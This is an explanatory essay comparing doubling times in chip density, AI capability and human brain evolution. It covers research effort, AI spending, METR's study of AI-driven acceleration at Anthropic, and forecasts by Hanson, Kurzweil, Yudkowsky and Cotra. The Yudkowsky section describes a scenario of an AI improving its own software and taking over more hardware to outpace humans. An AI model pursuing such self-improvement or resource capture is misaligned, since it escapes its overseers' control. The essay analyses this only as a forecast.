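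AI has no natural equivalent of a biological generation. On Lee's rounded figures, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or 5.5 doublings. It rose by 1.3 doublings between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The human brain took 67,000 generations to double, so AI's gain per generation is 370,000 times as large by OpenAI's numbering and 87,000 times as large by Anthropic's. The fourfold difference comes mostly from how often each company gives a model a new number. Calendar years are a better measure of how much time people have to adapt, and they do not depend on product names.

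## What drives growth in chips, AI and evolution

A doubling time describes how fast a quantity grows, but not what produces the growth or what it costs. Two chipmakers could both double the number of transistors on their chips every two years, one with a constant staff and the other by employing 7% more engineers each year. Their doubling times would be the same until the second company could no longer afford to add engineers.

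Chip companies and AI developers pay for the growth of their technology and can decide to spend more or less on it. The human brain grew through evolution, which nobody funded or could have sped up to keep to a schedule.

### The research effort behind Moore's Law

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research it took to keep Moore's Law going. They started from an equation that economists use in models of growth:

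growth rate = research productivity × research effort.

They assumed a steady growth rate of 35% a year, the log growth rate of a quantity that doubles every two years. To measure research effort, they added up the semiconductor research budgets of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

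Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, which is about 7% a year (ln 18 / 43 ≈ 0.067), or a doubling every 10.3 years. Chip density kept growing at the same rate, so research productivity must have fallen by a factor of 18. If researchers had stayed as productive as in 1971, density would have been doubling about every six weeks by 2014.

The size of the increase in research effort depends on which research is counted. Effort rose eightfold by the narrowest measure, for which Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research concerned semiconductors, and 26-fold by the broadest. Intel's effort rose 347-fold, but mostly because the company was so small at the start. In 1971 it was three years old and accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research.

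A rough estimate of progress without the additional researchers assumes that the effort needed for a doubling depends only on how dense chips already are. Effort rose 18-fold over the roughly 21.5 doublings between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14). With the 1971 workforce, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the tenth would have taken almost seven. The industry would have managed only about 10 doublings by 2014, with a clear slowdown by the 1980s.

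In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a blogger found it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the first. The blogger therefore found it unsurprising that the next doubling takes 25 times as many people. Measured by the transistors each researcher adds, productivity has risen sharply.

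Both descriptions fit the same data. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement. They admit that this is a convenience and suggest that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their definition is more useful for estimating how long a doubling time will last, because a doubling time also describes proportional growth.

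### Wright's law

Companies that spend more on research usually sell more chips too, and the experience of making them may itself lower the cost. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In symbols,

c = a · x^(−w),

where c is the cost of one unit, x is cumulative output, a is a constant and w is how strongly cost responds to output. If w is 0.32, each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20%.

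Moore's Law, generalised to any technology, makes cost depend on time alone, as c = b · e^(−mt). Wright's Law gives the same result if output x grows exponentially. Substituting x = x₀ · e^(gt) into Wright's formula makes the cost a constant times e^(−wgt), which is Moore's Law with m = wg.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Moore's law and Wright's law on the costs and output of 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the early part of a record and checked its predictions against the rest. Wright's law did only slightly better, because the output of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially.

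The laws give different forecasts once output stops growing. Suppose each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, and yearly output has doubled every year for a long time but then stays at its latest level. Cumulative output is then about twice the latest year's output, so the next 20% cut takes two years, the one after that four, and the third eight.

| Years since output levelled off | Cost under Wright's law | Cost under Moore's Law |
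|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 80 | 64 |
| 6 | 64 | 26 |
| 14 | 51 | 4 |

So far, nobody can tell whether AI chips improve because of production experience or because of research that would have gone ahead anyway. If production experience caused all of the 49% yearly gain in performance per dollar, while the computing power of the chips sold grew 2.5-fold a year, each doubling of output cut the cost of computation by 26%. Performance per dollar would then rise by only 16% a year if sales growth slowed to one doubling every two years. If the gain came from research that would have gone ahead anyway, it would continue at 49% a year. Falling costs may also drive sales, since buyers order more chips when computation gets cheaper.

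### Roadmaps as targets

Chipmakers planned together to keep pace with Moore's Law. From the early 1990s, the American industry wrote shared plans listing the line widths, materials and machines each coming generation of chips would need, and when. An international version, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, replaced them in the late 1990s and ran until 2016.

The plans let companies coordinate their timing. A new generation of chips needs printing machines, chemicals and design software from different companies, and none of these is much use until the others are ready. Every supplier could see from the published date when its customers would be buying. Chipmakers also had to assume that their rivals would meet the date, so missing it was risky.

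Bloom and colleagues note that research programmes often treat the doubling of transistor density as a goal. That would help explain their data, because an industry with a fixed target spends more when the work gets harder, which keeps growth steady while research productivity falls. The steadiness of Moore's Law is therefore evidence of both what the technology allowed and how much companies were willing to spend. But a target doesn't guarantee progress. Clock speeds stalled after 2005 even though chipmakers wanted them to keep rising.

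AI has no shared roadmap of this kind, though companies do announce goals. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Companies can also try to slow progress. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI developers to slow down voluntarily. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea, while NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump opposed it.

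### Spending on AI

Rising spending has been the largest source of growth in training compute, and budgets are still rising quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is quadrupling every year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, which means it doubles every six months. OpenAI's is tripling every year, which means it doubles every seven and a half months. The chip industry's research effort took 10.3 years to double, so the two companies' compute spending is doubling 16 to 21 times as fast.

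Much of this money pays for serving customers rather than for research. Epoch AI estimates, from figures reported near the end of 2025, that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion that year on compute for training and development and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. The second amount would roughly double if customers used Claude twice as much, even if Anthropic did no additional research.

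Budgets also have a limit. Anthropic's annualized spending was nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Fourfold annual growth would take that to $640 billion in two years and about $10 trillion in four, roughly a third of what the US economy now produces. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the first limit is a shortage of chips that labs can take over from other users. OpenAI and Anthropic can raise their share of the world's AI computing power for a few more years, but continued growth after that would require an economic transformation.

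According to the equation of Ho and colleagues, growth in spending contributes about 0.21 of the 0.57 units of capability that the leading models gain each year. If spending stopped growing, progress would slow by a bit more than a third. The slowdown would probably be larger, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

### METR's study of Anthropic

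The most detailed evidence on what drives progress inside an AI company is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to examine how much AI was speeding up its own research, and a small team did so from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees. The list of what they saw, quoted by thezvi, includes scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of the code that employees wrote. METR accepts no payment for such work, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that AI companies give it access and tokens.

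METR estimated a speed-up of about twofold on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

That last figure suggests that Anthropic sped up more than the industry. Before METR's study, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might simply be catching up after lagging on the ECI. He wrote that the cause might also be an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring future progress forward without making the faster pace sustainable.

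METR is confident that growth in training compute has not accelerated. Compute therefore still adds to capability at its old rate, and other factors must account for the whole speed-up. In Ho and colleagues' industry-wide figures, compute contributes 0.27 units of a yearly gain of 0.57, and everything else contributes 0.30. If the yearly gain doubles to 1.14 units and compute still contributes 0.27, the rest must rise to 0.87, almost three times its old value.

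METR's tentative estimate is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2, AI provided 0.8 of the increase, and without it the company would now be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. With the low estimate of 1.3 the figure is 1.06, and with the high estimate of 3 it is 1.4. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but cannot explain why it has lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

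The public evidence for the 80% is thin. Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the figure they gave a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal poll answers very weak evidence.

Counts of code have a similar problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The week's work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 0.56 of a week, so the researcher gets 1.8 times as much done. Even instant coding would only double the researcher's output. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, used standard economic models to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of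 Kwa's colleagues disagree with this argument, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and the published version leaves out the majority of the evidence METR found most informative and convincing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

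METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgment more than it would like. There is some reason to trust that judgment, since ETV Bharat reports that METR criticised Anthropic's August public risk report for understating the acceleration. But outsiders cannot recalculate the 80% figure themselves.

The finding also covers only tasks with clear answers. The index that METR used consists largely of tests whose results a computer can check, and AI is likely to speed up that kind of research, so the figure could overstate progress in general. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might change. The estimate could be too low if AI takes over more kinds of research.

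### How selection enlarges brains

Brain growth had no budget, target or researchers behind it. Individuals differ in brain size, and children inherit part of the difference. If individuals with larger brains raise more children, the next generation's brains are a little larger on average. Breeders calculate the change with

R = h² · S.

Here S is how far the parents' average lies above the population average, h² is the share of the variation that children inherit, and R is the resulting change in one generation. When S and R are measured in standard deviations, R is the rate in haldanes.

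Gingerich's long-term rate for the human lineage is about 0.0001 haldanes. If h² was 0.5, which is plausible but impossible to measure in fossils, the parents' average had to exceed the population's by only 0.0002 standard deviations. For a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres, that is 0.02 cubic centimetres. This difference would arise if, in each generation, the person with the smallest brain out of about every 20,000 had no children.

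Natural selection has no aim, and intelligence affects it only by changing how many children survive. A larger brain also needs more food. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, and more than half in young children. Doubling a brain of 700 cubic centimetres adds about 8 watts, or 165 kilocalories a day for life. Larger brains spread if better foraging or cooperation provides more than this extra energy. Otherwise, selection favours brains that stay the same size or shrink, which is one possible reason for the long pauses in brain growth in the fossil record.

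Energy supply limits brain growth, but nobody can raise it to meet a target, as a company can raise its budget. Companies hired more engineers when doubling chip density got harder, but a lineage whose brains stop growing has no similar response.

If the standard deviation stays at 10% of brain size, every doubling takes the same amount of selection, but the brain's energy use doubles each time. Going from 1,400 to 2,800 cubic centimetres would add 16 watts, about a fifth of what an adult uses at rest.

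### Progress per unit of effort

Dividing the rate of progress by the growth rate of effort gives a different ranking than comparing doubling times. The table shows this ratio for chips and for METR's time horizon since 2023.

| Output | Measure of effort | Output doublings a year | Effort doublings a year | Output doublings per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | Research spending divided by graduate pay | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.2 |
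| AI time horizon | Cost of training leading models | 2.79 | 1.81 | 1.5 |
| AI time horizon | OpenAI's compute spending | 2.79 | 1.58 | 1.8 |
| AI time horizon | Anthropic's compute spending | 2.79 | 2.00 | 1.4 |

AI's time horizon has doubled more than five times as often as chip density did, but each doubling of effort produced about three times as many doublings in chip density as in AI's time horizon. AI looks fast partly because developers have increased their spending much faster than chipmakers ever did over a comparable period.

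The comparison is only rough. Doubling density is not the same amount of progress as doubling task length, and measuring chips by line width instead would halve their figure to 2.6. The spending data are also recent, while the horizon trend goes back to 2023, and growth in the horizon depends on the whole industry rather than any one company's budget.

Better measures of effort are hard to find. The series that Bloom and colleagues built stops in 2014, before the boom in AI chips. Counting researchers no longer measures effort in AI well, because AI now does part of the research. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. If that were the right measure of effort, the time horizon would double only about 0.2 times per doubling of effort, and research productivity would be collapsing. More likely,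 a dollar spent on agents buys much less research than a dollar spent on a person. METR had Anthropic's headcounts and records of algorithmic efficiency, which could be used to calculate a better figure, but Anthropic keeps them private.

In evolution, the closest equivalent to effort is the number of individuals who die or stay childless because their brains are too small. At a rate of one in 20,000 individuals per generation, doubling brain size over 68,000 generations takes about three such cases for every member of the population. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, that is about 30,000 cases over 1.7 million years. The true number could be many times higher, because selection in one period often reversed earlier changes. Fossils don't show how large the population was or why any individual left no children.

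## Forecasts that pass from one growth rate to another

Several writers have placed brain evolution, economic growth and computing in one sequence and used it to forecast what comes next. These forecasts depend on an accurate doubling time for each stage, and they also assume that the jumps in growth rate between stages follow a rule that will hold for the next jump.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's paper, the source of the 34-million-year doubling time for the largest animal brain, is mainly about world product, the value of everything people produce. He treated economic history as a series of growth modes, long periods in which the economy grows at one steady exponential rate. He used 54 estimates of world product going back to 2 million BC. For most of that time, the estimates are based on population and the assumption that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence.

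He combined the modes in two ways. In the simpler model, world product is the sum of several exponential curves, each of which starts out tiny and eventually outgrows the one before. In the other, he joined an old curve x and a new curve y with the formula

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a),

which economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum. A larger a gives a sharper switch to the new growth rate, and an a close to zero gives a very slow blend of the two rates. In the best fit, a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which also made farms more productive.

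| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Began to dominate, sum | Doubling time, CES | Began to dominate, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 550 million BC |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

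The two models fit the data about equally well, with average errors of 1.8% and 1.7%, but they disagree about industry. The CES model gives industry a doubling time of 6.3 years, though the world economy has never doubled that quickly. In this model, growth in the 1990s was still a blend of farming's slow rate and industry's fast one, so the economy had not yet reached industry's growth rate.

Hanson assumed that the next growth mode would speed up growth about as much as earlier ones had. In the CES model, which he preferred, the doubling time fell about 150-fold from brains to hunting, 250-fold from hunting to farming and 145-fold from farming to industry. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. The same method in the sum model gives 0.1, 0.05, 1 and 4 years. The two models fit equally well, and together their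 forecasts range from just over a week to four years.

One of the three CES factors depends on brain size, even though Hanson is cautious about comparing brain size with world product. The table repeats the calculation with two of the other biological doubling times in place of his brain figure.

| Biological quantity | Doubling time | Speed-up to hunting | Doubling time of next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
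| Functional genome length | 376 million years | 1,680-fold | 1.4 days |
| Largest animal brain | 34 million years | 152-fold | 2 weeks |
| Brain volume, human lineage | 1.7 million years | 7.6-fold | 10 months |

Without biology, only two transitions remain. The hunting growth rate is also poorly known because it depends on very few early population estimates. Hanson used a population of about 10,000 in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC, which gives 5.6 doublings in 1.25 million years. That is one every 220,000 years, almost exactly his result. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he conceded that the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras are "pretty poor".

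To test the method, Hanson refitted both models using only data up to 1900. The sum model predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, mostly because it put the move to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than dates.

Both of Hanson's models have become less accurate since he published them. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to the foundation Open Philanthropy, while Hanson's sum model implies 2.4-fold growth over that period and his CES model 2.7-fold. The post *Hyperbolic growth* lists successive doubling times for world output of 40 years (ending in 1940), 20 years (1960), 15 years (1975), 20 years (1995) and then more than 20. Over the past half-century, the economy has therefore moved away from a 6.3-year doubling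 time.

The same history can also look like one continuous acceleration. Open Philanthropy's study found that the economy has doubled faster, on average, as it has grown larger, with no need for separate growth modes. The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Hanson fitted one that reached infinite output in 2004, with an average error of 10%. More flexible versions may fit better, but the data may be too weak to show whether growth came in separate modes or accelerated continuously. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, a researcher who had built a detailed model of the same history doubted that the mathematics gave more insight than informal debate.

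Hanson's forecast is still unresolved in 2026. Two of the dates he calculated for the next transition, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 or 2120. He expected a new growth mode to start small and grow at roughly its eventual rate long before it affected the whole economy. The number of scientific journals, for example, had doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when world product took about a century to double. AI is a candidate for the next mode by that test, since training compute doubles every 5.2 months.

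But Hanson also pointed out that many things grow much faster than the economy and that they "almost always slow down" when the economy's size begins to limit them. Very rarely, a fast process changes the economy so much that the whole economy speeds up to match it. The doubling time of AI compute does not show which of these will happen. Spending on AI is already large enough that a few more years of growth at the present rate would test whether the economy limits it or speeds up to match it.

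### Kurzweil's chart of accelerating change

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil plotted about 20 events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. The chart's horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on log scales. The gap is two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells, and 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. The points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil concluded that evolution and technology form one accelerating process, leading to a "Singularity" in the middle of this century, when machines improve themselves too fast for unaided people to follow.

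Ray Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the rate of progress in the year 2000, the 1990s count as ten years of progress, the 1980s as five and the 1970s as two and a half, so the whole 20th century adds up to about 20 years. The decades of the 21st century count as 20, 40, 80 and so on, which adds up to about 20,000 years.

On the chart, the gap between events shrinks roughly in proportion to how long ago they happened, so at the present, whenever that is, the gap reaches zero and the rate of events becomes infinite. A rate that doubles every decade never becomes infinite, so the chart does not follow that rule. The chart's line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) extended it to the previous month and found that major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart.

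Modis (2012) suggests in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that the line may appear because people remember recent events better than distant ones, so fewer old events make it onto a list of milestones. This bias could produce the pattern without any real acceleration, and it would make every generation think it was living just before a singularity. Modis, a physicist, recalls someone telling him that his list should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet.

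His own list of 28 milestones has the pattern that fading memory would produce. It has between two and four milestones in every tenfold stretch of time from a billion years ago to a century ago. The century before 2000, the 900 years before that and the 9,000 years before those each contain about the same number. Real acceleration could also produce this pattern, so the chart cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

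To answer the charge of selective choice, Kurzweil combined 15 lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same acceleration. Combining lists corrects for one person's quirks, but not for a bias that all the compilers share because they lived at about the same time.

Modis, who had collected the data for his own research, considers only 12 of the 15 lists independent. He had received one list without dates and supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. The dates in both relied heavily on the other lists. Only Sagan's list covers the whole period with independent dates.

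Modis thinks growth that looks exponential is usually the early part of an S-curve,

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀))),

where M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as an exponential. When growth has reached a share p of the ceiling, the matching exponential is too high by p / (1 − p), which is 15% when p is 13%. Until growth has covered about an eighth of the distance, it is hard to tell the two curves apart.

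To fit both curves to his milestones, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all milestones are equally important, so a milestone followed by a gap half as long counts as twice as much change. The measure therefore automatically shows acceleration wherever the listed events get closer together. His data ended in 2000.

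| Milestone after 2000 | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential curve implied milestones every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later, neither of which happened. Twenty years after his first forecasts, Modis found in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the three milestones expected by 2018 under an exponential trend had occurred. He still expected the next one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

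The failure of the exponential does not confirm the S-curve. If capable AI arrived in 2022, it came 11 years too early for the S-curve. Modis has also set a ceiling too low elsewhere. In 2012 he allowed for at most eightfold further growth in the number of transistors on a microprocessor, ending in the late 2020s. Between 2016 and 2025, the number in NVIDIA's top AI chips rose 13.6-fold.

Kurzweil's forecasts for specific dates have done better than his chart. He expected computers to pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse so that people cannot tell it from a human, by the end of the 2020s. Language models can already do this in many ordinary conversations. He was too optimistic about hardware. He expected price-performance to keep doubling about every year and to speed up, but on AI chips it has lately doubled every 1.7 years. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving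 Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* reports that he is even more confident in his original prediction in his later book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

### Yudkowsky on returns to intelligence

Hanson and Kurzweil extend a historical pattern, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, thinks researchers should instead look for the mechanism that produces growth. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and so on, because designing machines is an intellectual task. Whether this process runs away depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

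Yudkowsky explains this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of k new neutrons. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. The reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released at once had been enough to give the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the doubling time depends on the delay as well as on k, and here the delay made it 1,200 times longer.

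For AI he describes three cases:

- **k below 1.** Each further gain in performance needs exponentially more computing power, so self-improvement soon fizzles out.
- **k slightly above 1.** AI adds to a world economy that already grows by reinvesting its output, and growth speeds up gradually.
- **k far above 1.** An AI improves its own software and takes over more hardware, and it passes human ability within a short time.

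Yudkowsky's evidence for the last case comes partly from human evolution. If each equal gain in ability had required ten times as much evolution as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. It did not, so the returns to evolution were not falling that steeply. He also argues that economic history understates what AI could do, because people have never been able to use inventions such as farming, science and computers to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could.

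He calls his summary of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified". It measures evolution's effort by time alone, but a larger population also produces more mutations for selection to work on. By Hanson's figures, the human population grew 50-fold between 2 million BC and 750,000 BC. If effort scales with population, the later step may have taken far more effort than the earlier one, even over a similar length of time.

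Under Moore's Law, people designed every generation of chips at human thinking speed. Suppose the designers were instead programs that ran on their own chips and worked twice as fast after each doubling. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year and the one after that six months, and any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. Bloom and colleagues' data imply that each doubling takes about 14% more research effort than the last. With that increase, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, and the total would stay below 4.7 years.

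That calculation covers only thinking. Designers also need factories, test chips and experiments, which don't speed up when the designers think faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers AI that improves only software, which avoids the need for new factories. It identifies two remaining obstacles. A fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation of AI can take months, the same kind of delay that slowed the Chicago reactor. Forethought thinks both could be surmountable, because better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments and training runs need.

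Hanson had disputed Yudkowsky's approach on his blog in 2008, in a debate later republished as a book. In posts such as "Abstraction, Not Analogy", he defended the use of general concepts that economists had already tested on past growth. Yudkowsky answered in the 2013 paper that relationships found in past data can break down when the process that produced them changes, which economists call the Lucas critique. A shift to an economy whose researchers are improvable software would be such a change.

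The other dispute is about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky describes Hanson as believing that no single AI could matter much compared with an economy of more than seven billion people, and that AI would improve mainly through the work of that whole economy. He notes that Hanson had not confirmed this description. Hanson still expected fast growth, and had predicted that the economy might double every month to a year once machines could replace skilled workers. But in his picture, people everywhere would see it coming and have some chance to react.

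Events up to 2026 give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. METR credits AI with most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic, so the feedback Yudkowsky described seems to exist, but a roughly twofold speed-up is far from his third case. Growth has also depended on billions of dollars' worth of chips from many suppliers, as Hanson would have expected. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI solves protein structure prediction after improving itself far beyond human level, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved that problem in 2020 without any self-improvement. Nobody has yet measured k, and a single doubling of the pace is compatible with values above or below 1.

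### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. Her report estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take, using six comparisons with biology, or anchors, and when that many would become affordable. One of them, the evolution anchor, counts all the computation that animals' nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

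Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out the calculation:

1. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. (A billion years, the figure Cotra starts from, is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶.)
2. About 10²⁰ animals are alive at any moment, and Cotra treats them all as nematodes, which are tiny worms.
3. Each animal's nervous system does about 10⁵ operations a second.
4. Multiplying the three gives 10⁴¹ operations.

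Estimating the total computation performed over evolution avoids several problems with comparing doubling times. The total is in the same unit as training compute, and that unit has a true zero. It does not matter that brains grew in bursts or that evolutionary rates depend on the interval over which they are measured. The total also includes the many animals under selection at the same time, which a growth rate for one lineage leaves out. The remaining question is how much computation a training run needs, which a developer can compare directly with a budget.

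Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that repeating evolution on a computer would require simulating the environment as well as the neurons, and that the anchor's total leaves out this extra computation. By contrast, Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, calls the evolution analysis very conservative, because machine learning can improve much faster than trial and error by natural selection. Evolution selected for survival, so most of the computation in the worms that the anchor counts had nothing to do with intelligence.

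Another way to check the total is to estimate how much solar energy Earth has received and how many operations it could have supported, as Ahuja and Schmidt did in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. The upper limit is 2 × 10⁴⁰ operations if living things turned energy into computation as efficiently as the human body does, and 6 × 10⁴⁰ if they were as efficient as the human brain. The smaller of these limits is a fifth of Cotra's figure. Training compute currently grows fivefold in a year, so the correction matters much less than the choice of anchor.

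Cotra's lowest anchor, the computation in one person's brain from birth to adulthood, is about 10²⁴ operations, 17 orders of magnitude less than her evolution anchor. Three estimates based on how neural networks learn gave roughly 10³⁰, 10³³ and 10³⁶. Her forecast gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% and put the chance of transformative AI by 2052 at 50%.

The largest training runs now use about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the figure for a human lifetime, but the world economy has not entered a new growth mode. Cotra adjusted the lifetime figure upwards to about 10²⁸ because today's training methods need much more data than children do. Reaching the evolution anchor would take another 47 doublings, or about 21 years at one every 5.2 months. Spending could not keep growing at its present rate for even half that time.

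Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast in February 2026. Cotra's numbers implied that effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, doubling every six and a half months. It grew 10.7-fold a year, doubling every three and a half months. Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% or so she expected. She had taken most of her estimate for algorithms from one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on that estimate than on any other main part of the model.

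A later version of the model, with corrected growth rates, gives 2030. The review also puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ operations, 10,000 times Cotra's figure, but the anchor has so little weight that this hardly affects the result.

Critics still disagree about how useful the biological anchors were. According to Astral Codex Ten, the method worked apart from one badly estimated input. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo praised the model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute required, which is the hard part of the forecast. Yudkowsky, who had always distrusted the anchors, later argued in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that bad timelines had misdirected funding. He had expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. Progress came earlier than Cotra forecast, but mostly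 through more compute and better algorithms within the existing approach.

### What observers can infer from their own evolution

Cotra's total is for Earth, the only planet where researchers know that intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) examines the common argument that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, capable engineers should be able to do so before long. They point out that anyone able to make this argument must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. Human existence is therefore weak evidence of how hard the task is.

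This could raise the evolution anchor greatly. Suppose evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in a million planets like Earth, and the nervous systems of the animals on each planet perform 10⁴¹ operations. A developer who copied the process without Earth's luck would expect to need 10⁴⁷ operations. So 10⁴¹ is a safe upper limit only if a typical Earth-like planet would also have produced human-level intelligence. The fossil record of human brains has the same problem.

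Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that does not depend on human ancestry, such as similar abilities that evolved separately. In slides on the topic, Shulman considers octopuses, crows and elephants. Their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm, so considerable intelligence has evolved more than once since then. Observers could have existed even if those other lineages had not become intelligent, so their intelligence is better evidence than ours that it evolves easily from such an ancestor.

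According to the slides, three explanations remain open. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from a flatworm-like ancestor. The step from chimpanzee-level or crow-level intelligence to human-level intelligence may be very hard. Or the ancestor may have had an unusually good nervous system design, which all its descendants inherited. In the last case, comparing the lineages cannot reveal the rare luck, because it came before they split.

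Repeating evolution would be slow even without bad luck. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Shulman and Bostrom estimated that matching its computation would take more than a century of Moore's Law. The largest training runs are now 47 doublings short of Cotra's figure, which would take about 95 years at one doubling every two years. Developers have not tried to repeat evolution, and they train models largely on text that people have written. Their progress is evidence about the difficulty of AI regardless of how much luck intelligent life on Earth required, though it relies on the products of the one species that evolution made intelligent.
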